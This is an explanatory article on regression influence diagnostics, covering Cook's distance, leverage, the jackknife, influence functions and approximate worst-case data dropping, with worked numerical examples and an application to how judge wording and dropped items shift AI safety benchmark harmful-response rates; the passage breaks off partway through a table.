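# How far dropped data or a changed specification can move an estimate: regression influence diagnostics and their use on AI evaluation results

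## Estimates, robustness checks and what can be changed

Influence diagnostics are statistical methods that measure how much an estimate depends on particular observations in the data. They were developed mainly for linear regression, the standard way of fitting a straight line to data. The best known is Cook's distance, which R. Dennis Cook introduced in 1977. Analysts have mostly used these tools to look for single odd points, such as a mistyped number or a patient unlike all the others. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) showed that removing less than 1% of the sample could overturn the conclusions of several economics papers. The same concern applies to tests of AI systems, whose results are often published as a single percentage. In these tests, the evaluator could also have chosen many things besides the data differently.

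### A regression and its standard error

Suppose six pupils receive between one and ten hours of tutoring, and their school records how many points each gains on a test. The numbers are invented and small enough to check by hand.

| Pupil | Hours | Points gained | Gain predicted by the line | Residual | Slope without this pupil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 2.78 | +2.22 | 0.81 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 3.42 | −0.42 | 0.62 |
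| C | 3 | 4 | 4.06 | −0.06 | 0.64 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 4.70 | −2.70 | 0.60 |
| E | 10 | 9 | 8.52 | +0.48 | 0.58 |
| F | 10 | 9 | 8.52 | +0.48 | 0.58 |

Ordinary least squares picks the line that minimises the sum of the squared residuals, where a residual is the observed value minus the value on the line. Here the line is 2.15 + 0.64 × hours. The estimate of interest is the slope, which means that each extra hour is associated with an increase of 0.64 points. A specification is the complete set of choices that turns the data into the estimate. This one uses a straight line with an intercept, takes hours as the only explanatory variable, and minimises squared residuals.

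The slope has a standard error of 0.20. This means that if the school drew many new groups of six pupils at random from the same population and fitted the same specification to each, the slopes would have a standard deviation of roughly 0.20. The estimated slope of 0.64 is a little over three standard errors from zero, so it is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, even with six pupils.

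A robustness check shows how one particular change would affect this estimate. The analyst makes the change and runs the analysis again (a refit), without imagining that the sample is redrawn. The resulting estimate can't be worked out from the standard error. Without pupil A, the slope is 0.81. If the analyst keeps all six pupils but forces the line through zero, on the ground that a pupil with no tutoring should gain nothing, the slope is 0.92.

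Broderick and her co-authors examine a trial in Mexico that widened access to small loans for some 16,500 households. They regressed business profit on whether a household was in the treatment group, and the estimated effect was a loss of 4.55 dollars per fortnight with a standard error of 5.88. When they removed one household and refitted, the effect became a gain of 0.40 with a standard error of 3.19. This change of sign matters little by itself, because the original estimate was within one standard error of zero and had never established a sign. Removing 15 households is more serious, because it produced a statistically significant gain of 7.03. These figures also imply that the single household accounted for about 70% of the original squared standard error, which a reader could not have learned from the reported standard error alone.

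As a sample grows, an estimate's confidence interval shrinks towards zero width, but the predicted effect of dropping the worst 1% of observations does not. Broderick and colleagues show that both are proportional to what they call the noise, which is roughly the standard deviation of the estimate multiplied by the square root of the number of observations, N. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 × noise / √N on either side of the estimate. The predicted effect of dropping the worst 1% is the noise times a factor that approaches a constant as N grows. This factor is about 0.027 when the influence of individual observations follows a bell curve, and it never exceeds 0.1. With a factor of 0.027, the two quantities are equal at around 5,400 observations. In larger samples, removing the worst 1% can move an estimate further than its confidence interval extends, even if the model is correct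 and the data contain no gross outliers. The standard error still correctly measures the uncertainty from random sampling. Broderick and colleagues recommend the check as a complement to it, and do not advise discarding results that fail.

### The parts of an AI evaluation result

AI safety tests commonly report a harmful-response rate as their main result. The evaluator sends a model a list of requests for harmful content, a judge labels each response as harmful (1) or harmless (0), and the rate is the share of harmful labels. This rate is the intercept of a regression with no explanatory variables, and each label's residual is the label minus the rate.

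The procedure that produces the labels is much more complicated. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, uses the term "evaluation protocol" for all the operational steps of an evaluation, from choosing test items to scoring outputs. For a harmful-response rate, the items are the requests. The evaluator also chooses the number of attempts the model gets at each request, the wording and layout around the request (the prompt format), and the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is. If the model works as an agent, a scaffold supplies its tools and manages its calls. The judge may be a fixed rule or another language model with written instructions.

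The last step is aggregation, the rule that turns labels into one number, and it can change the estimate substantially. Suppose every request has a 10% chance of drawing a harmful response on each of five independent attempts. Averaging over attempts gives a rate of 10%, but counting a request as harmful if any attempt was harmful gives 41% from the same labels.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible items. For 0-or-1 scores with one attempt per item, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n the number of items. The variance comes partly from which items were drawn and partly from which responses the model gave, and extra attempts reduce only the second part. In Miller's worked example, where item difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a second attempt at every item cuts the variance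 by a third, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. The formula also assumes that items are independent. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

Some people who quote a rate don't want to generalise to unseen items. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards agency, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy across the larger population of similar questions. The usual interval, built from the spread of scores across items, is valid for the population but too wide for the fixed set. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the population.

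Whichever target the evaluator picks, the interval doesn't account for changes to the rest of the protocol. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, measured the effect of changing the judge's instructions. Zhang collected one response from each of six models to each of the 400 requests in HarmBench, a public safety benchmark, and then had a single judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, label the stored responses under twelve sets of instructions. All twelve contained the same definition of harm. The harmful-response rate of one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the instructions. By Miller's formula, the standard error of either figure is only about 2 percentage points, so the gap is at least ten standard errors wide. Most of the gap came from surface wording, since two versions with the same structure and the same framing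 of the judge's role differed by 20 points. The effect varied by model, and GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points across all twelve sets. Zhang had no human labels to compare against, so the study shows that the wordings disagree but not which of them is right.

Deleting items could have the same effect, but only if many were deleted. To bring a rate of 37.5% on 400 responses down to 13.3%, someone would have to remove 112 responses, all labelled harmful. Removing four harmful responses, 1% of the data, lowers the rate by about 0.6 percentage points.

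### Three kinds of change and what they cost to check

HarmBench contains 100 requests about copyright, and Zhang's rates were more sensitive to judge wording in this category than in any other. An evaluator who distrusts that part of the result could drop those 100 observations from the calculation or give them less weight, leaving every remaining response and label unchanged. The evaluator could instead change the specification by giving the judge a different standard for paraphrased text. This leaves the model unchanged but may change the labels on its responses. Or the developer could remove copyrighted books from the training data and retrain the model. That produces a different model, and its answers to requests unrelated to copyright may change too.

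The cost of finding out by refitting differs enormously between these.

| Change | What a refit requires |
|---|---|
| Drop or reweight scored items, attempts or votes | Recalculation from stored labels |
| Change the aggregation rule or the statistical model | Recalculation from stored labels |
| Change the judge or its instructions | New scoring of stored responses |
| Change the prompt format, sampling settings or scaffold, or add items | New model runs, then new scoring |
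| Change the training data | Retraining, then new model runs and new scoring |

Recalculating an estimate takes little computation once the analyst knows which observations to drop, but an exhaustive search for the ones whose removal changes it most can be infeasible. There are about a billion ways to choose four observations from 400, and Broderick and her co-authors calculate that checking them all would take more than 33 years at one second per regression. For 16 observations out of 16,500, *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) gives a figure of over 10⁴⁶ years.

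New scoring requires running the judge but not the model under test. Zhang obtained nearly 29,000 judgements from 2,400 responses. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, also reused responses. They ran 13 models on the prompt sets of five safety benchmarks and scored each response with all five benchmarks' methods, so 65 batches of responses yielded 325 harmful-response rates. Because the scorers share the same responses, a difference between two of them on the same batch cannot come from the model answering differently the second time. A new prompt format or scaffold requires new responses, because the old ones are answers to a different input.

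Retraining is by far the most expensive refit, and few developers would retrain a large model to check one benchmark figure. A reliable prediction of the effect would therefore be more useful for retraining than for other refits, though it would also be the hardest to verify.

### What Cook's distance leaves open

Cook's distance is a single number that measures how far the fitted values move when one observation is dropped. In linear regression, it can be computed exactly from the original fit, without refitting. A result can be fragile even if no observation has a large Cook's distance.

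The tutoring data show why. Pupils E and F each have a Cook's distance of 0.06, against 0.70 for pupil A. Removing either of them lowers the slope only from 0.64 to 0.58, but removing both lowers it to −0.80. Among the other four pupils, more tutoring went with smaller gains, so the positive slope depended entirely on E and F, who each had ten hours. When only one of them is dropped, the other keeps the line almost where it was, so each seems to have little influence on its own. Statisticians call this masking. The two single-deletion effects add up to a fall of 0.12 in the slope, while the actual fall is 1.44. Each single-deletion effect is correct, but, as Huang and colleagues note, the sum of exact single-deletion effects need not equal the effect of removing the group.

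Cook's distance also does not bound how far a different specification can move an estimate. Forcing the line through zero moved the tutoring slope to 0.92, further than deleting any single point did. Rewording the judge's prompt is even further from what such diagnostics measure, because it replaces the labels they are computed from.

The alternative to refitting is a linear prediction, which calculates how fast the estimate responds to a very small version of a change at the original fit and extends that rate to the whole change. When the prediction is accurate, a single sort can replace a billion regressions, or a calculation can replace a training run. It is an open question for which of the three changes (to the evaluation observations, the specification or the training data) the prediction is close to the refitted result.

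## Dropping one observation: Cook's distance, the jackknife and the influence function

Ordinary least squares is a good test case for the linear prediction because, unlike most other estimators, it has an exact formula for the effect of dropping one observation.

An invented dataset has five observations, with x = 0, 1, 2, 3, 9 and y = 3, 2, 1, 0, 9. The first four lie exactly on the falling line y = 3 − x. The fifth lies far to the right and well above that line, and including it changes the sign of the slope, making the least-squares line y = 0.6 + 0.8x.

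### The exact effect

Let X be the table of explanatory variables, with one row per observation and one column per coefficient. Here X has a column of ones for the intercept and a column of x values, so the number of coefficients, p, is 2. xᵢ is row i written as a column, y is the list of outcomes, b is the list of estimated coefficients, and a prime means that rows and columns are swapped. The least-squares estimate solves the normal equations, X′X b = X′y.

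Each observation adds one term to both sides of these equations. Splitting off observation i, and writing X₋ᵢ and y₋ᵢ for the data without it, gives

(X₋ᵢ′X₋ᵢ + xᵢxᵢ′) b = X₋ᵢ′y₋ᵢ + xᵢyᵢ

Moving xᵢxᵢ′b to the right-hand side turns yᵢ into the residual, rᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢ′b:

X₋ᵢ′X₋ᵢ b = X₋ᵢ′y₋ᵢ + xᵢrᵢ

The estimate without observation i, written b₋ᵢ, solves the same equation without the last term. Subtracting one from the other leaves

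b − b₋ᵢ = (X₋ᵢ′X₋ᵢ)⁻¹ xᵢrᵢ

Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, use these steps to get an exact formula for dropping a whole set. For a single observation, one more step removes the need to invert a new matrix each time. Multiply (X′X)⁻¹xᵢ by X₋ᵢ′X₋ᵢ, which equals X′X − xᵢxᵢ′. The result is (1 − hᵢ)xᵢ, where hᵢ = xᵢ′(X′X)⁻¹xᵢ. It follows that

b − b₋ᵢ = (X′X)⁻¹xᵢrᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)

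Everything on the right comes from the original fit. The observation's leverage, hᵢ, is the i-th diagonal element of the matrix H = X(X′X)⁻¹X′, which turns the observed outcomes into fitted ones. Hoaglin and Welsch, in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, call H the hat matrix because statisticians write fitted values as ŷ, or "y-hat". Leverage is how much an observation's fitted value rises when its own outcome rises by 1. The leverages of all observations sum to p. For a straight line, hᵢ = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)²/Σ(xⱼ − x̄)², where x̄ is the mean of x. The last observation has leverage 1/5 + 36/50 = 0.92, so raising its y by 1 would raise the line at x = 9 by 0.92.

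| x | y | Residual | Leverage | Slope without it | b − b₋ᵢ for the slope | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | +2.4 | 0.38 | 1.03 | −0.232 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 2 | +0.6 | 0.28 | 0.83 | −0.033 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1 | −1.2 | 0.22 | 0.77 | +0.031 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0 | −3.0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 9 | +1.2 | 0.92 | −1.00 | +1.800 | 17.25 |

The quantity rᵢ/(1 − hᵢ) is the distance from yᵢ to the line fitted without observation i. The last observation lies only 1.2 above the line fitted to all five, because it has pulled that line up towards itself. The line fitted to the other four predicts −6 at x = 9, which is 1.2/0.08 = 15 below the observed value. Someone looking for large residuals would pick out the points at x = 3 and x = 0 instead.

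High leverage alone doesn't make an observation influential, because leverage depends only on x. If the last observation had y = −6, its leverage would still be 0.92, but dropping it would not move the line. Such a point is useful because it makes the slope estimate more precise. For this reason, Welsch and Kuh (1977) warn in *Linear Regression Diagnostics* against setting aside all high-leverage points.

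The last observation would have a leverage of exactly 1 if the other four all had the same x. The fitted line would then pass through the last point whatever its y, and without that point the slope could not be estimated.

### DFBETA, DFFIT and Cook's distance

The difference b − b₋ᵢ is called DFBETA, and it has one value for each coefficient and each dropped observation. To judge its size, Welsch and Kuh divide it by an estimate of the coefficient's standard error, s₋ᵢ√cⱼⱼ, and call the result DFBETAS. Here s₋ᵢ is the residual standard deviation estimated without observation i, and cⱼⱼ is the coefficient's diagonal element of (X′X)⁻¹. DFFIT is the change in an observation's own fitted value, hᵢrᵢ/(1 − hᵢ). For the last observation it is 13.8, because the fitted value is −6 without that observation and 7.8 with it. Dividing DFFIT by s₋ᵢ√hᵢ gives DFFITS.

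Neither scaled version is defined for the last observation, because the other four lie exactly on a line and s₋ᵢ is zero. Real data rarely fit a line exactly, but in a small sample s₋ᵢ can come close to zero and make these diagnostics very large.

Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, wanted one number per observation that covers all the coefficients together. The starting point was the joint confidence region, an ellipse (or its equivalent in more dimensions) around b that contains the plausible combinations of coefficients. Cook's distance measures how far b₋ᵢ lies from b on the scale of that region:

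Dᵢ = (b − b₋ᵢ)′ X′X (b − b₋ᵢ) / (p s²)

Here s² is the sum of squared residuals divided by n − p, or 18/3 = 6. Substituting the deletion formula cancels one of the inverse matrices and leaves xᵢ′(X′X)⁻¹xᵢ, which is the leverage, so

Dᵢ = rᵢ²hᵢ / (p s² (1 − hᵢ)²)

Cook's distance for the last observation is 1.44 × 0.92 / (2 × 6 × 0.0064) = 17.25. The squared movements of all five fitted values sum to 207, and dividing that by p s² = 12 also gives 17.25.

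Cook also wrote the distance as tᵢ²/p multiplied by hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ). The studentised residual tᵢ is rᵢ divided by its own standard error, s√(1 − hᵢ), and measures how badly the observation fits. The ratio hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ) measures how much the observation's position in the explanatory variables contributes to the distance. Cook gave an example of four hypothetical points that have the same distance, with studentised residuals of 1, 1.73, 3 and 5.20 and respective leverages of 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. An analyst could reject the last two as outliers in y but would have to look at the explanatory variables to see why the first two matter.

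Cook's distance combines an observation's residual and leverage, so it can pick out an observation that neither would alone. Cook applied it to US economic data for 1947 to 1962, in which six variables predict total employment. The year 1956 had the largest studentised residual and 1962 had the highest leverage, but 1951 had the largest Cook's distance. Cook noted that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War.

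Cook's distance combines the changes in all the coefficients, so it can also mislead about the one the analyst cares about. In the example, the observation at x = 3 has the largest residual and the third-largest Cook's distance, but dropping it changes only the intercept, because 3 is the mean of x. Cook gave a version for a single coefficient, which is the squared change divided by the squared standard error. For the slope and the last observation, it is 1.8²/0.12 = 27. This version cannot exceed p times the ordinary distance (a product of 34.5 here), so a tiny Cook's distance rules out a large effect on any coefficient, measured in standard errors.

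### Why the cut-offs are conventions

Textbooks and software give thresholds for all of these diagnostics. The most widely used come from *Regression Diagnostics*, the 1980 book by Belsley, Kuh and Welsch that grew out of this work.

| Diagnostic | Usual cut-offs | Size-adjusted value for n = 5, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage | 2p/n | 0.80 |
| DFBETAS | 1 or 2; or 2/√n | 0.89 |
| DFFITS | 1 or 2; or 2√(p/n) | 1.26 |
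| Cook's distance | 1; or the median of an F distribution | 0.88 |

Sources disagree on the fixed cut-off for DFBETAS. SAS's *The REG Procedure* reports that Belsley, Kuh and Welsch recommend 2 as a general cut-off, while Pomona College's *Leverage Points and Residuals* (2013) lists 1 for medium-sized data sets and 2/√n for large ones. University of Virginia Library's *Detecting Influential Points in Regression with DFBETA(S)* states that no perfect cut-off exists.

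Leverages sum to p, so their average is p/n, and the usual cutoff is twice that. Welsch and Kuh give a partial justification for this cutoff. If the explanatory variables are jointly normal, an exact calculation shows that the 95th percentile of one observation's leverage is near 2p/n when the sample size and number of variables are moderate. Few real explanatory variables are jointly normal, and a yes-or-no treatment indicator is not normal at all.

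In large samples, the adjusted cut-off for DFBETAS, 2/√n, flags many observations that barely move the estimate. When the estimate is a simple mean, DFBETAS is approximately the studentised residual divided by √n, so the rule flags any observation with a studentised residual above 2 in absolute value. In 10,000 clean, normally distributed observations, that would be about 450, and each one near the threshold moves the mean by only 0.02 standard errors. The fixed cut-off of 2 flags an observation only if it moves the estimate by more than two standard errors, which almost never happens in a sample of that size. The fixed cut-off is therefore more useful for checking whether a conclusion depends on one observation, and the change in the estimate in its original units is more useful still.

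Cook compared Dᵢ with the F distribution with p and n − p degrees of freedom, which sets the size of the confidence region. If Dᵢ equals the median of that distribution, dropping the observation moves the estimate to the edge of the 50% region. Cook thought this might be a cause for concern, and preferred the estimate to stay well within the 10% region whichever observation is dropped. In the example, dropping the last observation moves the estimate to the edge of the 97.7% region. Dropping the observation at x = 0 moves it to the edge of the 34% region, and dropping the one at x = 3 moves it to the edge of the 20% region. Both exceed Cook's 10% limit, but their Dᵢ values are below the common threshold of 1. The percentages put the distance on a readable scale, and Cook called them "descriptive levels of significance". They are not the probability of seeing such a distance by chance.

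Welsch and Kuh advised against turning the diagnostics into formal tests, because such tests would overemphasize residuals and depend on the errors having a bell-shaped distribution. Konrad and Kuschnig instead object to fixed thresholds, because these don't account for how large the greatest influence would be in an ordinary sample. They derive a formal test that does.

### The jackknife

Computing the estimate n times, each time without one observation, also gives information about sampling error. Maurice Quenouille introduced the idea in 1949 to reduce bias and developed it further in 1956. In 1958 John Tukey extended it to standard errors and confidence intervals and named it the jackknife because, like a pocketknife, it is a rough tool that does many jobs.

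Quenouille's correction works for estimators whose bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. It compares θ̂, the estimate from all the data, with θ̄, the average of the n estimates θ̂₋ᵢ that each leave out one observation i. Estimates from n − 1 observations have slightly more bias than θ̂, so the gap between θ̄ and θ̂ indicates how fast the bias changes with sample size. The jackknife estimates the bias as (n − 1)(θ̄ − θ̂) and subtracts it from θ̂. For example, dividing the sum of squared deviations of the five y values by n gives a variance of 50/5 = 10, but this formula gives variances that are too low on average. The average of the five leave-one-out variances is 9.375, so the estimated bias is 4 × (9.375 − 10) = −2.5 and the corrected variance is 12.5, the same as dividing by n − 1.

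Tukey's standard error is the square root of

(n − 1)/n × Σ(θ̂₋ᵢ − θ̄)²

The factor in front is much larger than the 1/(n − 1) of an ordinary variance because the leave-one-out estimates share nearly all their data and so differ little from each other. Tukey reached the same formula through "pseudo-values", nθ̂ − (n − 1)θ̂₋ᵢ. The method treats them as n independent observations, and their average is the corrected estimate.

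For the slope in the five-point example, the pseudo-values are −0.13, 0.67, 0.92, 0.80 and 8.00. Their standard error is 1.50, and the last observation contributes almost four fifths of the sum of squares in the formula. Their average is 2.05, so the bias correction moves the slope from 0.8 to 2.05. This correction is poor because least squares has no bias to correct if the straight-line model holds, and the estimated bias of −1.25 is too small to be noteworthy given the jackknife standard error of 1.50.

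Tukey suggested treating the corrected estimate, divided by its standard error, as a Student's t statistic with n − 1 degrees of freedom. In *Bootstrap Methods* (1979), Efron examined this suggestion with the bootstrap, which recomputes the estimate on new samples drawn with replacement from the observed data. He found "only slight encouragement" for the usual jackknife t tests.

Leaving out single rows also assumes that the rows are independent. If someone enters each of the five observations twice by mistake, the ten rows contain no new information, but the row-by-row jackknife standard error falls from 1.50 to 0.21. Dropping one copy of the last observation lowers the slope only to 0.67, because the other copy remains. The two pupils with ten hours of tutoring masked each other's influence in the same way. Dropping whole groups of dependent rows avoids this problem. With G groups of equal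 size, the jackknife formula uses G in place of n and one estimate per omitted group. Dropping the duplicates in pairs restores the standard error to 1.50. For a test with many questions about each passage, the natural group is the passage. For a time series, Welsch and Kuh suggest deleting sequences of neighbouring observations.

Group deletion doesn't help with every estimator, because the jackknife also assumes that the estimate responds smoothly to the data, and the median doesn't. In a sample with an even number of observations, the median is the midpoint of the two middle values. Deleting any observation from the lower half moves the median to the upper of those two values, and deleting any from the upper half moves it to the lower one. There are therefore only two different leave-one-out estimates, however large the sample, and the jackknife standard error depends entirely on the gap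 between them.

That gap shrinks as the sample grows, but its size relative to the true standard error stays random. Efron showed that the jackknife variance divided by the correct variance approaches a random quantity with mean 2 and variance 20, rather than converging to 1. *Jackknife variance estimator for the sample median*, from the University of Toronto, reports a simulation of 10,000 samples of 50 observations. Intervals meant to contain the true median 95% of the time contained it 70% of the time. To reach 95%, they had to extend 15.33 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96. The bootstrap estimates the median's variance correctly in large samples.

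### From deletion to a derivative

In a 1972 Bell Laboratories memorandum, Louis Jaeckel replaced deletion with a very small change in weight. Every observation starts with weight 1, and dropping it sets the weight to 0. Jaeckel's infinitesimal jackknife instead uses the rate at which the estimate changes with that weight, measured at weight 1. This rate is the observation's influence score, ψᵢ. The method estimates the variance as the sum of the squared scores, Σψᵢ².

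Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, asked a similar question about a whole population. Think of an estimator as a rule T that assigns a number to any distribution F, as the mean does. Mix in a small share ε of observations that all have the value z, and see how fast the number changes:

IF(z) = limit, as ε → 0, of [T((1 − ε)F + εδ_z) − T(F)] / ε

Here δ_z is the distribution that puts all its mass at z. For the mean, the influence function is z minus the population mean. It is unbounded, so a small share of observations can move the mean by any amount if they are extreme enough. For the median m, it is 1/(2f(m)) when z is above m and −1/(2f(m)) when z is below, where f(m) is the population density at the median. For a regression slope, it is (x − μ)e/σ², where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of x and e is the observation's distance from the population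 line. An observation is therefore influential if its x is far from the mean and it lies far from the line.

When the observed sample replaces the unknown population, Hampel's influence function at observation i equals n times the influence score ψᵢ. According to *Bias, Consistency, and Alternative Perspectives of the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2021), the infinitesimal jackknife, the influence curve and the delta method (the standard way to approximate the variance of a smooth function) are one method with three motivations. The sample version of the influence function can differ from the population version. For example, the median's influence function is well behaved in a population with a smooth density, but a sample is a set of separate points, and the derivative at the sample doesn't capture how the median jumps from one point to the next.

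### Influence scores for any smooth estimating equation

Many estimators have no explicit formula, and software finds them by solving equations. Logistic regression, for example, has to be solved by repeated approximation. Broderick and colleagues use a general result that covers these cases. Suppose the estimate θ̂ solves

Σ wⱼ G(θ̂, dⱼ) = 0

where dⱼ is observation j, wⱼ is its weight, and G is a smooth function with as many components as there are parameters. If a weight changes, θ̂ must change too, to keep the sum at zero. Differentiating both sides with respect to wᵢ produces two terms, one from the weight itself and one from the movement of θ̂:

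G(θ̂, dᵢ) + A × (dθ̂/dwᵢ) = 0, where A = Σ wⱼ ∂G(θ̂, dⱼ)/∂θ

Solving for the derivative gives the influence scores for all the parameters at once:

dθ̂/dwᵢ = −A⁻¹ G(θ̂, dᵢ)

The implicit function theorem guarantees that this derivative exists if G is continuously differentiable and A is invertible. If the result of interest is a smooth function of the parameters, such as a ratio of two coefficients, the chain rule converts the scores for the parameters into scores for that result. Computing the scores requires running the analysis once, inverting one matrix, and doing one multiplication per observation.

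In least squares, G is xᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ′θ), so A is −X′X and the scores are (X′X)⁻¹xᵢrᵢ. In logistic regression, where yᵢ is 0 or 1 and the model predicts a probability πᵢ, the residual becomes yᵢ − πᵢ and X′X becomes Σπⱼ(1 − πⱼ)xⱼxⱼ′.

### The missing factor

In least squares, the influence score is the exact effect of dropping an observation, without the division by 1 − hᵢ. The linear prediction therefore always has the right sign but understates the change by a proportion equal to the leverage, hᵢ. The shortfall is 1% of the change at leverage 0.01, half at 0.5, and almost all of it as leverage approaches 1.

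For the last observation in the example, the score is 6 × 1.2/50 = 0.144, so the predicted slope after dropping it is 0.656. The actual slope is −1, so the prediction misses 92% of the change. The observation at x = 0 has a score of the same size, −0.144, but dropping it changes the slope by only 0.23, compared with 1.8 for the last observation.

The reason becomes clear when the weight falls gradually. Welsch and Kuh give the exact estimate for any weight w on observation i:

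b(w) = b − (X′X)⁻¹xᵢrᵢ(1 − w) / (1 − (1 − w)hᵢ)

| Weight on the last observation | Refitted slope | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.66 |

At half weight, the last observation still largely determines the fitted line, and the slope has hardly moved. The slope reaches zero only when the weight falls to 1/11, and more than half of its fall happens between a weight of 0.1 and 0. The rate of change is 0.144 at full weight and 22.5 at zero weight. The linear prediction uses the full-weight rate throughout. The exact change of 1.8 is the geometric mean of the two rates, and Welsch and Kuh preferred it to either derivative partly because it is a compromise between them.

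In large samples without extreme x values, the factor hardly matters. In the Mexican loan trial, dropping one household flips the sign of the effect. That household's influence score predicted a change of 4.95 dollars, and refitting without it gave the same change. In a comparison of two groups, each observation's leverage is 1 divided by the size of its group, which is roughly 1 in 8,000 here because the 16,500 households were split about evenly. With leverage this low, the linear prediction is accurate even for an observation that is extremely influential because of a huge residual, as this household was.

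Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues (2018), in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, proved a general bound on the error. The proof assumes, among other things, that the estimating equation is smooth and that A stays safely invertible and doesn't change too quickly as the parameters move. They define a number δ that bounds how far the reweighting shifts the average of the G terms and the average of their derivatives. If δ is below a threshold, the error is at most a constant times δ². When the number of dropped observations stays fixed as the sample grows, δ shrinks, and the error shrinks faster than the effect the analyst wants to predict.

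In the five-point example, dropping the last observation makes δ at least 20, but the theorem requires δ to be below about 0.26, so it doesn't apply. An analyst using least squares doesn't need the theorem, because the leverages are available and the correction is exact. Outside least squares, the correction is usually only approximate. In logistic regression, for instance, dropping an observation changes the predicted probabilities, which changes the matrix A. Only a refit then gives the exact change, and refitting for a single observation takes little compute in a model of ordinary size.

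### Three standard errors for one slope

The same missing factor explains why three standard methods give very different standard errors for the slope of 0.8. The slope is a weighted sum of the outcomes, Σcᵢyᵢ, where cᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄)/50. If the errors are independent, its variance is Σcᵢ²σᵢ², where σᵢ² is the error variance at observation i. The last observation, the only one at x = 9, accounts for 72% of Σcᵢ², so the standard error depends mostly on the error variance there, and each method uses a different value for it.

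| Method | Error variance used at x = 9 | Standard error of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitesimal jackknife | r² = 1.44 | 0.21 |
| Classical formula | s² = 6 | 0.35 |
| Jackknife | r²/(1 − h)² = 225 | 1.50 |

The classical formula assumes that all errors have the same variance and pools the residuals to estimate it. The infinitesimal jackknife makes no such assumption and uses each observation's own squared residual. Written for all coefficients together, its variance estimate is

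(X′X)⁻¹ (Σrᵢ²xᵢxᵢ′) (X′X)⁻¹

This is the basic form of the "robust" standard error that economists routinely report when error variances may differ. For a general estimating equation, the corresponding formula is A⁻¹(ΣGᵢGᵢ′)(A⁻¹)′, where Gᵢ is G at observation i. Broderick and colleagues' "noise" is this standard error multiplied by √N. "Robust" here means only that the formula tolerates unequal error variances, not that it protects against dependence on a few observations.

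Squared residuals underestimate the error variance at high-leverage points, because the fitted line is pulled towards them. Under equal variances, the average squared residual is σ²(1 − hᵢ), which at x = 9 is only 8% of the true error variance. The jackknife instead uses the distance from the line fitted without the point, and the square of that distance is too large. It averages σ²/(1 − hᵢ), or 12.5 times the true error variance, because extending a line from x = 3 to x = 9 adds a large error. The jackknife then subtracts the mean of the leave-one-out estimates and multiplies by 4/5, which reduces the total somewhat. With these five x values and equal error variances, the infinitesimal jackknife's variance estimate would average about a quarter of the true variance of the slope, and the jackknife's about six and a half times.

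In ordinary large samples, the two jackknives nearly agree. Efron shows that their variance estimates differ by a factor that approaches 1 at the rate 1/n, and *Asymptotic equivalence of the jackknife and infinitesimal jackknife variance estimators* gives the result for certain smooth statistics. In regression, their agreement depends on every leverage becoming small, which doesn't happen if one observation always dominates.

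Efron also showed that the infinitesimal jackknife reproduces the classical formula, with n in place of n − p, if the analyst pairs every residual with every x value and adjusts for the artificially larger data set. Equal error variances would justify this pairing. In the example, the result is 0.27. Efron thought that without this step the method's generality made it inefficient, and he recommended assuming equally distributed errors when that is roughly justified, perhaps after transforming the data.

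The choice of standard error changes the conclusion here. The slope is 3.9 standard errors from zero by the infinitesimal jackknife, 2.3 by the classical formula and 0.5 by the jackknife. An analyst who switched to robust standard errors out of caution would report the strongest evidence for a positive slope. The classical formula is appropriate if the straight-line model is right and the errors have equal variances, but four observations between 0 and 3 and one at 9 can't confirm either assumption. With only three degrees of freedom, the classical 95% interval runs from −0.30 to 1.90. Dropping the last observation gives a slope of −1, well outside that interval.

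## Finding the few observations that would overturn a conclusion

Checking the effect of dropping each observation alone takes at most one refit per observation, and least squares needs no refits. Checking every small set takes far more computation because the number of sets rises steeply with their size. A sample of 400 has about a billion sets of four, and Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick (2023), in *Could Dropping a Few Cells Change the Takeaways from Differential Expression?*, count more than 10²³ sets of ten among 1,000 biological cells. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, calculate that even at a millionth of a second per set, checking every set of ten among 100 observations would take about 200 days, and checking every set of eleven would take about four and a half years.

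Broderick, Giordano and Meager avoid this problem by assuming that influence scores add up, so that dropping a set changes the estimate by the sum of its members' separate predicted effects. The worst set of four is then the four observations with the largest predicted effects in the chosen direction, which can be found by sorting. They call the resulting prediction the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation (AMIP) and use the same name for the method.

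### The AMIP procedure

The analyst first states the conclusion as a quantity with a threshold. For a positive and statistically significant coefficient, Broderick and colleagues consider three ways the conclusion could change, each of which happens when a particular quantity falls below zero.

| Change in the conclusion | Quantity that must fall below zero |
|---|---|
| The sign changes | The estimate |
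| The result loses significance | The lower end of the 95% interval (estimate − 1.96 standard errors) |
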